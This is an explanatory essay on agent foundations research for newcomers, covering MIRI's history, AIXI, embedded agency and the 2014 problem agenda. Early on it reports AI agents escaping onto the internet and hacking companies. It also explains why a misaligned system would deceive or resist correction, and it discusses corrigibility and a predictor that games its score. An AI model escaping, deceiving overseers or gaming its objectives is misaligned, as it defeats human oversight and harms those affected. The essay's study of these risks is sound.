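# Agent foundations research and the newcomer: finding a problem and knowing whether it is being solved

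## What agent foundations studies and what a newcomer needs from a research field

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are and how they should reason and decide. Researchers intend it as groundwork for AI alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. An agent, loosely, is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. People and chess programs are both agents. The research is mostly mathematics and philosophy, with tools from logic, probability and computability theory (the study of what a step-by-step procedure can work out). Few people work on it. The organisers of the third Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, planned for about 35 attendees (Iliad's *Announcing*).

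The name "agent foundations" comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Most of the agenda covered highly reliable agent design, which includes world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows) and reasoning about successors smarter than oneself. The rest covered AI systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and how to specify good goals. MIRI then put most of its effort into reliable agent design, so some people may use "agent foundations" to mean only that (Issawiki, *Agent foundations*).

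### The alignment problem

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system and have good grounds for trusting it. Their reason for expecting trouble requires no malice in the machine. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people are already using many of the resources in question. A system whose goal differed from what its makers intended would therefore have an incentive to take those resources, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. In 2014 this was an argument about machines that did not exist. By the summer of 2026, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post marking the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI agents at OpenAI had got out onto the internet and were hacking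 other companies. (So8res is Soares's username.)

Soares and Fallenstein think testing is not enough, because a capable system operating in the world will find strategies that no test contained. They also want a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. They draw an analogy to chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a branching tree of moves and replies refuted that argument. Nobody could build the whole tree, but engineers now knew what a practical chess program was approximating, and could ask whether a given shortcut made sense.

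*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) addresses newcomers puzzled that clever people spend their time on "weird pseudophilosophical questions". It argues that training an AI system means optimising a measurable stand-in for what people want, and that strong optimisation tends to produce results that score well on the stand-in but aren't what people want. Suppose a designer makes sure that the radio noise leaking from a device has zero correlation with the secret signals inside it. A clever eavesdropper may still recover information from more complicated statistical patterns. If the designer instead reduces the mutual information between noise and signal to zero, even a clever eavesdropper can learn nothing from the noise, because mutual information captures every statistical dependence between the two. Wentworth wants definitions of "goal", "optimisation" and "agent" that are equally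 robust. He concedes that his explanation mostly fails, because it gives abstract reasons for studying these questions without showing how researchers actually arrive at them.

### The standard picture: an agent outside its world

The field did not start from nothing. There was already an exact theory of an ideal learner, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His learner watches an unknown source that emits one bit at a time, and must predict the next bit. Every computer program that could have produced the bits so far counts as a hypothesis about the source, and shorter programs count for more:

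$$M(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $x$ is the string of bits seen so far, $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program gets about one in a million. To predict the next bit, the learner compares $M(x0)$, the total weight of the programs that continue $x$ with a 0, with $M(x1)$, the total weight of those that continue it with a 1. When the real bit arrives, the learner eliminates the programs that got it wrong. It learns only through this elimination, and the correct program is assumed to be on its list from the start.

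Solomonoff's learner only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step $k$ it sends an action $a_k$ into the environment and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, until a final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its rule as:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

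The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, applied here to programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will pick its best action at every later step. The $\arg\max$ on the far left gives the best current action.

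No machine can run AIXI, because no procedure can compute the sum over all programs. But it fully defines what a perfect agent would do, and under some assumptions it provably does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate. People still build on it. For example, Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that takes its name and much of its programme from the formula.

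### An agent inside its world

AIXI interacts with its environment the way a player interacts with a video game. The player sees the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can rewire the player's brain. Real agents lack this protection. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent *embedded* when it is a physical part of the environment it acts on, and smaller than that environment. For embedded agents, several parts of the standard picture fail at once.

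A simplified model first loses the channels between the agent and the world. Soares and Fallenstein retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead built a makeshift radio that used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed on a simulated board with only the "relevant" features.

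The next difficulty is that an agent smaller than the world cannot hold even one complete and correct description of it. The true hypothesis is therefore not among those the agent considers, and the agent cannot find it by eliminating false ones. AIXI has a similar problem, because it considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

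Even the idea of choosing becomes obscure. The usual way to evaluate an action $A$ is to work out the probability of a good result $B$ if the agent takes it:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If an agent understands its own workings well enough to be certain it will *not* take action $A$, it assigns $P(A) = 0$, and conditioning on $A$ means dividing zero by zero. The agent then cannot compare what it is going to do with what it might have done. An embedded agent also consists of parts that it can modify, so it needs some assurance that a modified version will keep its goals and that no part will start working towards a goal of its own.

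None of this stops anyone from building agents. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, points out that evolution produced humans without any model of what it was doing, and he expects that people could reach human-level AI in much the same way. He worries that people who build it this way may not know what their system is optimising for.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Most of the early work took place at MIRI, which describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem. Much of what outsiders could learn about the field, and when, depended on MIRI's decisions. MIRI's own history, in its strategy update of January 2024, gives most of these dates:

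- **2000.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the organisation to *speed up* smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decides that he was wrong, and around 2003 it turns to alignment.
- **2013–2014.** It takes its present name and makes agent foundations its focus. Soares and Fallenstein write the agenda.
- **2017.** It moves its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research.
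- **Autumn 2018.** Demski and Garrabrant release *Embedded Agency*, which MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists among its updates. The same newsletter points readers to Soares's explanation of why MIRI will by default no longer publish new results.
- **December 2020.** Soares writes that the 2017 push has "largely failed". MIRI (2024) dates the scaling back of its alignment research from about this time. Over the next two years the Agent Foundations team stays the same size, and MIRI makes no effort to expand it.
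- **2023.** Policy and public communication become the priority.
- **June 2024.** MIRI and the Agent Foundations team part ways, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expect this type of work to yield significant results in time. The researchers carry on independently.

By June 2026, to judge from MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its writers were producing daily digests of AI news for a general audience.

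### Three questions for a newcomer

Anyone thinking of joining a research field needs to know which problem to work on, what would count as solving it, and how to tell after a month whether the work is going well. In mature fields, the answers are so routine that researchers seldom notice them.

In number theory, Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A teenager can understand it. A proof or a single counterexample would settle it, and specialists could check either. Proving it took more than 350 years, but mathematicians could see partial progress along the way. Leonhard Euler dealt with $n = 3$ in the eighteenth century, and Ernst Kummer dealt with a large class of exponents in the nineteenth. When Andrew Wiles announced a full proof in 1993, a referee found a gap within months, and Wiles and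 Richard Taylor repaired it the following year. Wiles had worked almost alone for seven years before the announcement, so a mature field doesn't guarantee early encouragement. But he could check for himself whether each step of his argument was valid.

Choosing a suitable problem is harder than understanding one, and mathematicians get help with that too. A doctoral student has a supervisor to help with the choice. Before *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments*, a five-day American Institute of Mathematics workshop in autumn 2026, the organisers invited participants to send in open problems, both specific ones that might yield some progress within the week and more ambitious ones. They also planned lectures on the background to particular problems.

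In image recognition, by contrast, researchers could measure progress with a shared test. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, entrants trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then submitted its guesses for photographs whose labels they had not seen. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Nobody had to understand the network to see that it had won. A beginner with a new idea could run the same comparison and learn within days whether it improved the results. The weakness of such a test is that the score is only a stand-in for the ability people care about. For example, a program can score well on photographs of cows by recognising the grass around them.

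### Clear problems, important problems and "legible" ones

A clear problem may still not be worth a year of a newcomer's time. Someone could correctly prove a new theorem about how fast some variant of AIXI learns, and the theorem might have no bearing on any machine that anyone will build. Soares guessed in 2018 that most people outside MIRI would consider even its newer, more software-based research to be of academic but not practical interest.

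A problem can also seem important before anyone can state it precisely. Soares observes that some dangers seem to arise only once an AI system is reasoning about the real world, whereas a Go program reasons only about a Go board. He suggests that the dangerous system must contain something like a small representation of reality, but admits that he cannot say why a hunter-gatherer's muddled beliefs about a forest full of spirits would qualify when a chessboard does not. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle", he writes, and in his view nobody had yet managed it for alignment. The work of getting there, which he calls *deconfusion*, consists of replacing muddled concepts with ones that people can think with.

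Cryptographers once called a cipher secure if nobody had broken it. In the 1980s they began to define security exactly, in terms of what an eavesdropper with limited computing power could learn from a message. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has founders from cryptography who hope to do the same for AI safety. They say that definitions and constructions developed together in cryptography, so a new protocol sometimes revealed the right concept. A newcomer may therefore have to start without a finished definition, because the definition may only come from doing the work.

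Here, a problem is *legible* if an informed outsider can understand its statement, importance and success criterion without private explanation. AI safety writers also use the word in another sense. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), a problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it remains unsolved. A problem can be legible in one sense but not the other. A puzzle about self-reference may be clear to a logician but mean nothing to a policymaker, while a policymaker can readily understand that an AI system might deceive its operators, even if no researcher can state what would count as ruling that out. The two senses are still related, since Dai expects problems that are obscure to leaders to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected.

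Alignment researchers often describe their field as *preparadigmatic*. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared concepts, model problems and standards of success that let scientists get on with ordinary work. A preparadigmatic field has not yet agreed on these. Altair (2023) describes working in such a field in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He is an independent researcher with no adviser or teammates. He keeps a list of examples that a theory of optimisation should sort out, such as a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution, and a bottle cap that stops water from spilling, and looks for a definition that handles them all. He expected even incremental results to take years and hoped to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of the third year. He declined to give firmer estimates because they would feel like a lie.

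One reader replied that agent foundations seemed important, but "how would we know if we were making real progress?" MIRI had faced the same difficulty. In 2018, Soares recommended MIRI's newer research partly because it seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. He explained that until then, MIRI had needed recruits whose research taste was extremely close to its own.

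## How the 2014 research agenda stated its problems

Soares and Fallenstein offered the "tractable open problems" in their agenda as a guide for researchers eager to start work on alignment. In early 2015, such a researcher had an eleven-page overview to read, along with six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography.

The overview exists in two versions. The first, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), set out the problems. MIRI later retitled it to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, and announced the change in a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The retitled version became a chapter in a 2017 anthology.

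### Four tests for choosing a problem

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines. They used "tractable" for open problems that "are concrete and admit immediate progress". Nobody in 2014 had a design for a smarter-than-human system, so nobody could begin aligning one. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted questions that almost any such system would raise and that a theorist could start on immediately.

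An uncrowded problem is one that few people are working on and that ordinary AI research may never solve. The 2014 agenda describes program verification, which uses proofs to show that software meets its specification, as crucial for reliable AI. It leaves the topic out mainly because an active community was already studying it.

A focused problem is one whose solution would help people build aligned systems in particular. Soares and Fallenstein feared that someone might build a powerful AI before anyone had the tools to use it safely. They concede that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people more like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but they argue that this progress would help the designers of aligned systems most.

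The last test is whether people could safely leave the problem to future AI systems. Most systems with a goal would have an incentive to improve their vision, so a capable enough AI could safely take over research on computer vision. But it would be foolish to ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove that incentive.

Only tractability concerns the researcher, while the other tests concern whether the world needs the answer. A shortage of colleagues is a disadvantage for a beginner. In program verification, by contrast, a newcomer in 2014 could take a course, use standard tools and submit work to referees who knew the subject.

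### What chess was supposed to show

Soares and Fallenstein also defended making the problems so theoretical, mainly by analogy with chess. They argued that a programmer needed Shannon's idea of the search tree, as well as a rule that identifies checkmate, before writing a practical chess program.

In July 2015, MIRI used this argument to find problems by asking what would still be unsolved if the task were far simpler. In one example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, and an indestructible box gives the computer a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A version of AIXI that considers only programs up to some length would learn to answer very well, so in principle, people already know how to solve computer vision. But nobody knows how to program even that computer to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. MIRI chose to work on problems like this.

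A solution in principle can be a long way from a practical one. *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, puts the gap for chess at 47 years. But the article also argues that anyone who cannot state a program that would work with unlimited computing power is still confused about what the task involves.

Poe did not know how a machine could choose a chess move, but he knew what winning was, and any chess player could have recognised a machine that played well. Alignment is harder in this important respect. For many of the problems in the agenda, nobody could yet write a precise test for a solution, so a newcomer had to work out what a solution should achieve as well as how to achieve it.

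### The fifteen boxed problems

Both versions of the agenda contain the same fifteen problems, set off from the main text in almost the same words. Soares and Fallenstein label fourteen of them technical and one philosophical. With the surrounding explanations taken into account, they compare as follows:

| Problem | Question | Are its objects defined? | Is there a success criterion? | Could an outsider check an answer? |
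|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized Induction | What prediction problem does an agent face inside the world that computes it? | No | Partly: an answer needs a set of environments, a simplicity weighting and a score | Only whether the parts are there |
| Ontology Identification | How can one find the things a goal refers to inside a model of the world? | The goal can be; the model is not | No general one | In small artificial worlds |
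| Theory of Counterfactuals | What theory always picks out the best action available? | No: "available" and "would happen" are open | Yes in words, but it rests on the undefined terms | Can find failures |
| Logical Counterfactuals | If a fixed procedure chose differently, what would follow for other algorithms? | Algorithms yes, the supposition no | "Satisfactory" | Can find failures |
| Impossible Possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? | Mostly | Partly: "approximate" is open | Yes, once someone fixes the kind of approximation |
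| Logical Priors | What starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory and possible to approximate? | Mostly | Only for the approximation | Single properties, by proof |
| Vingean Reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about smarter agents? | No | One constraint: no working out every action in advance | Can reject answers that break the constraint |
| Löbian Obstacle | How can an agent trust others that reason as it does, without paradox? | Yes, within formal logic | Partly: "very high confidence" is open | A logician could check the proofs |
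| Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that an agent may be dangerously flawed? | No | No | No |
| Utility Indifference | Can an agent switch preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within an agreed model |
| Domesticity | How can an agent be given a safe incentive to have little impact? | No | No | Can find failures |
| Multi-Level World-Models | How can an agent build layered models in which its goals can be located? | No | Depends on Ontology Identification | No |
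| Ambiguity Identification | Which distinctions do the training data leave open? | Partly | Not an exact one | In small examples with a planted ambiguity |
| Operator Modeling | How can a system model its operator and extract the operator's preferences? | No | Two conditions, in loose terms | Not until someone defines "preferences" |
| Normative Uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one should do? | No | No | Only by weighing arguments |

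Utility Indifference comes closest to the standard of Fermat's last theorem, because it is a yes-or-no question that a construction or a proof of impossibility would settle within an agreed model. Impossible Possibilities, Logical Priors and the Löbian Obstacle also deal mostly with things that logicians had already defined, so a logician could start on any of them without holding a view about AI. An ordinary reader can see at once why people would want an AI that accepts correction (Corrigibility) or leaves the world mostly alone (Domesticity), but neither box contains a definition or a test.

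Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that "it is not yet clear which properties are desirable in a logical prior", or which are possible. They also say that a formal account of corrigibility "remains elusive", and that researchers were working on toy problems in the hope that what they learned would carry over.

Each box ends with a reference for further reading. Twelve of the fifteen references are to MIRI's own technical reports, so outsiders who found a box unclear mostly had to look for help from the people who had written it. One of the other three, for Utility Indifference, is to a paper that had not yet come out. The reference for Corrigibility, "Soares and Fallenstein (2015)", seems to be a slip, because it is the same as the one for Logical Priors and MIRI's paper on corrigibility has four authors.

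### Naturalized induction: what is the problem?

Induction here means learning from past observations to predict future ones. In the Naturalized Induction box, Soares and Fallenstein ask what the induction problem is for an agent that is part of its environment. They want to know which environments contain the agent, what makes one of them simpler than another, and how to score the agent's performance.

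Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, shows what a full answer would look like by giving one for Solomonoff's learner, which stands outside the world it predicts. An environment $M$ is any program that writes out a sequence of bits. An agent $A$ sees the bits so far and gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. Its score against $M$ is:

$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t} \big[ M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t) \log (1 - A_t) \big]$$

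Here $M_t$ is the bit that arrives at turn $t$, and $A_t$ is the probability that the agent gave to a 1. Suppose the bit is a 1. With natural logarithms, an agent that gave it a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 points. One that gave 0.5 loses about 0.7, and one that gave 0.1 loses 2.3. A perfect predictor scores zero. The overall score adds up the results against every program, with more weight on simpler ones:

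$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, S_M(A)$$

where $\langle M \rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$. No machine can calculate this sum, but its meaning is exact. Two mathematicians who disagree about which of two agents predicts better are disagreeing about something they might settle by proof.

An agent inside its world needs the same ingredients, and Soares finds a problem with each. Most programs do not contain the agent, so there is little point in testing it against them, but nobody has defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of possible environments should also include the real universe, and nobody knows for certain what structure it has. A physicist two centuries ago might have been satisfied with a set of Newtonian worlds. This uncertainty also makes it hard to say which possible worlds are simple.

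Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it observes. For example, a robot that shuts itself in a dark cupboard will predict its camera images extremely well, but it is unclear whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict. It is also unclear whether it should get credit for building a new sensor.

Solomonoff's learner cannot model a world that contains itself, even if it considers only programs that take at most a million steps per turn. Running all of those programs takes the learner more than a million steps per turn, so any world that contains the learner also exceeds the limit. The learner therefore excludes every such world and assigns zero probability to its own existence.

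Soares also describes the Heating Up game, a small case that the standard picture cannot represent. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's chosen actions, so the heat the agent gives off while thinking cannot destroy the prizes.

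A newcomer can use this to find gaps in a proposal. A proposal without a scoring rule is incomplete, and one that cannot represent the Heating Up game has missed something. But these checks do not help anyone choose between two complete proposals that both handle the game. Soares also admits that "it is not yet clear how to approach the problems" he has described, which is hard to reconcile with an agenda of problems that supposedly allow immediate progress.

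### Ontology identification: how much diamond is in a Turing machine?

An agent with a goal has to predict possible futures and judge which are better. To set aside human values, Soares supposes that the goal is to make diamond. The agent's score, which a chemist would easily understand, is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

It is hard to apply because the agent's picture of the world is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer running a program, that happens to predict the agent's observations well. Nothing inside it has to be labeled "carbon". AIXI avoids this difficulty because its reward is a number in its observations, so it never has to look inside its hypotheses. But rewarding an agent for *seeing* diamonds would not work, since it could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

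The online article *ontology identification* works through an obvious fix to the point where it fails. The fix is to have the agent consider only worlds built from atoms, described in a fixed format. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects, so the goal and the model use the same vocabulary.

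The real world runs on quantum physics, but the agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits its observations contains an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

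A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and carry on making diamond. The article calls this adjustment "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. No formula can settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds, and the original goal did not mention neutrons, so somebody has to choose. The article suggests setting such cases aside and first solving a version in which carbon has only one isotope.

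This problem gives a newcomer a more specific goal than Naturalized Induction does. According to the article, it would be "major progress" to describe, even purely in theory, how an agent could assign probabilities to models with at least two levels and switch between them in some meaningful way. An engineer does this when thinking of an aircraft wing as a shape for one purpose and as a collection of atoms for another. The article also suggests starting with causal networks as hypotheses, because in a causal network one can at least ask what caused a picture of a diamond. The idea could fail if the best network simulated some other program.

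An outsider could test a method on a small simulated world whose designer knows where the diamond is, but success there would be little evidence that the method could still work after an unforeseen discovery in physics. The article's final goal, a theoretical analysis of rebinding that "seems to say something useful", is also loose, so people can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis meets it.

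### Is stating the problem the research?

Soares and Fallenstein saw filling the gaps in the table as their job. Solomonoff's definitions led to tools that computer scientists still use, such as Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated a string is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Soares and Fallenstein expected a formal statement of naturalized induction to produce tools of similar value. In the 2014 text, they warned against trying to "provide an answer before we have finished understanding the question". MIRI added in 2015 that without a formal understanding, "we may not be able to tell when we're making progress".

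MIRI gives good historical examples. People trying to make sense of probability ran into paradoxes for centuries, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before electronic computers existed. According to MIRI, the founders of Google DeepMind named Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, which builds on Hutter's theory, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

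But these examples are all successes. MIRI does not say how many people tried to formalise an intuitive idea and failed, so a newcomer cannot use the examples to estimate the odds of success.

The formal statement of a problem sometimes came after its solution. Soares notes that Solomonoff originally posed his induction problem in terms of its idealised solution, and that Hutter did the same with AIXI. The scoring formula above is a later reconstruction. RESI's founders similarly say that definitions and constructions in cryptography developed together. If that is typical, a beginner may do better to build a rough candidate solution and see what it gets wrong than to spend a year polishing a definition.

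Turing's work also shows how much of a question can already be clear when a young outsider takes it up. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any formula of first-order logic is valid. Their question was precise except that nobody had an exact definition of "procedure". Turing, then in his early twenties, supplied one and proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Church had reached the same answer independently, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave other mathematicians a good reason to accept them. In Naturalized Induction, by contrast, the environments, the weighting and the score are all open.

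### What changed in the retitled version

The selection tests come near the end of the 2014 text. The retitled version moves them to the introduction, which helps readers who want to know why the agenda includes these problems. The definition of "tractable" hardly changes, and the boxed problems are stated no more precisely.

The claims around the problems later became more modest. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that in safety-critical work it was "crucial that the theory come first"; later, they wrote that only "certain theoretical insights" had to. They first said that progress would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, then changed this to "markedly" easier. They also added that, although the topics seem open to progress in the near future, it is "less clear whether they can be fully solved", which matters to anyone about to spend years on one of them.

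The revision also removed a useful argument from the 2014 text, which was that even if nobody can find fully satisfactory theories of decision-making and logical uncertainty, researchers still need to understand the obstacles well enough to trust an AI system with the remaining work. On that view, a clear explanation of why an approach fails counts as a result. A beginner is much more likely to produce such an explanation than a theory of naturalized induction.

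### Does "tractable" help with a first project?

For Soares and Fallenstein, a problem is tractable if somebody can start on it, even if it is impossible to finish or there is no agreed way to recognise a solution. In July 2015, MIRI described tractable problems as ones on which "we can do productive mathematical research" today, where "we" meant people who had already been thinking about these questions for years.

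*MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, gives a more helpful standard. Research should be technical wherever possible "so that clear progress can be shown", for example by finding a solution that would work with unlimited computing power. A newcomer can turn this into an exercise by trying to write the diamond-making program for the Jupiter-sized computer and looking for the function that nobody knows how to fill in. This is a good way to find a gap, but it does not show whether a proposed way of filling it is correct.

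The partial results in the agenda are probably a better guide for choosing a problem than the word "tractable". Soares and Fallenstein report that Bárász and colleagues had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate without being exploitable. They also report that Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable logical prior, which Sawin and Demski then proved no computer can approximate. A proof like this is valuable to an outsider because it is correct whether or not anyone at MIRI finds it interesting. The agenda also includes partial solutions to the Löbian Obstacle and Utility Indifference, but none to Naturalized Induction. Someone choosing a first project in 2015 would have done well to avoid Naturalized Induction, even though it is the first problem in the document.

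Picking a problem that might matter was harder. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) writes that deciding which loose threads to pull is "very much a question of mathematical intuition", and that the reasoning behind these intuitions is very difficult to pass on. He hoped that outsiders would find it easier to judge MIRI's intuitions once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

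According to Marquart's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* (2017), the largest result by July 2017 was logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It came from the area where Soares and Fallenstein had said they did not know which properties to ask for. Researchers at MIRI evidently made progress without a success criterion, but an outsider starting from the same problem statement would have had to guess which properties those researchers would care about.

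## Reading guides and the Embedded Agency sequence

To guess well, an outsider needed to know roughly what MIRI's researchers knew, and MIRI kept a reading list for that purpose. Louie Helm wrote the first one, "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", which started Soares on the path to a job at MIRI. Soares wrote a replacement shortly before the 2014 agenda came out, and MIRI promised to update it regularly as new lines of research opened up.

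### Soares's research guide

Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for students who want to become MIRI researchers and for professionals moving over from other fields. He starts with textbooks on set theory, computability, logic and probability, then gives a reading list for each part of the agenda. He advises readers to learn the basics, pick one part and study it in depth, and to switch to another topic if they find one dull.

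The lists would have brought readers closer to current research on some topics than on others. Corrigibility was so new that "a paper or two" brought a reader up to date. There were many technical reports on reasoning about smarter successors, and Soares admits that most of the additional ones "don't explain their motivations well".

He illustrates logical uncertainty with a simple picture. A ball goes into a box and comes out of one of two chutes, depending on the machine inside. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box lacks a fact about the world. Someone else may have the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path. Ordinary probability theory can't represent the second person's uncertainty, because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know. The picture takes a minute to absorb, but the next step is a set of research papers in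 mathematical logic.

Soares writes that newcomers can enter the field by attending a MIRI workshop, although these were infrequent and had few places, or by making progress alone. The fastest way to start, he writes, is to read MIRI's research forum, "note the open problems people are working on, and solve one". But he warns that the forum exists for researchers who are "already on the same page", so its posts "can be quite opaque". The guide was supposed to give newcomers the background they lacked. It covers the mathematics but doesn't help a beginner judge which of the forum's problems is the right size for a first attempt.

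MIRI had promised regular updates, but in a March 2019 note at the top of the guide it says that it has only lightly updated the text since 2015. It advises programmers to apply to its workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, which required no familiarity with its research. It recommends that people who want to learn about the problems read *Embedded Agency* instead of the guide. In a second note, from June 2022, MIRI says that it is hiring less and has stopped running the workshops. It suggests that readers with questions contact Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, a different organisation, or post on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appears.

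A LessWrong user later asked whether the guide was enough preparation for the newer lines of research that people around MIRI had started. A researcher who had joined MIRI in 2015 replied that the reading list had hardly changed since before then, and admitted to having read almost none of the books on it. The researcher defended the list's general idea that people entering a preparadigmatic field should study foundations broadly, but advised anyone planning to spend two years on the mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job to discuss the plan first with somebody who worked there. That is good advice, but it means the guide could not replace a private conversation.

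### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant released *Embedded Agency* in 2018 as ordinary text and as a hand-drawn comic. They released it as a paper in early 2019 and substantially updated all versions in August 2020.

The comic has two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, so he stands outside the world he acts on, as AIXI does, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to change, which makes her an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

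Demski and Garrabrant split the mystery of Emmy, their example of an agent that is part of its environment, into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Most of the problems come from Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. Naturalized induction, for example, is now part of embedded world-models, and corrigibility is part of robust delegation. The 2014 agenda listed things that would be useful for aligning AI, while Demski and Garrabrant treat the problems as pieces of one puzzle about how the world works.

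The new headings made it harder to check MIRI's forecasts against its results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) makes this comparison for its earlier forecasts. In 2016 MIRI had expected little progress on reasoning about smarter successors and significant progress on value learning and error tolerance, but the opposite happened. Most of this work now fell under the single heading of robust delegation, so the two errors partly cancelled out. MIRI pointed this out and added a breakdown under the old headings.

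### Decision theory: how to take the smaller bill

Demski and Garrabrant describe a reasonable-looking program that takes a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar bill, even though its only goal is to make money.

The program has access to its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the program picks. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Surprisingly, such a proof exists. To see why, let $P$ be the sentence "if the program takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

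1. Suppose that someone can prove $P$. The program, if it searches for long enough, will find the proof and take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The program's own logic is strong enough to prove this.

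Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, supplies the last step. With $\Box P$ meaning "$P$ is provable", it reads:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

So $P$ is provable, and the program finds the proof and takes the 5. More computation does not prevent this. The claim that the program would get nothing for taking the 10 is true, but only vacuously, because it never takes the 10.

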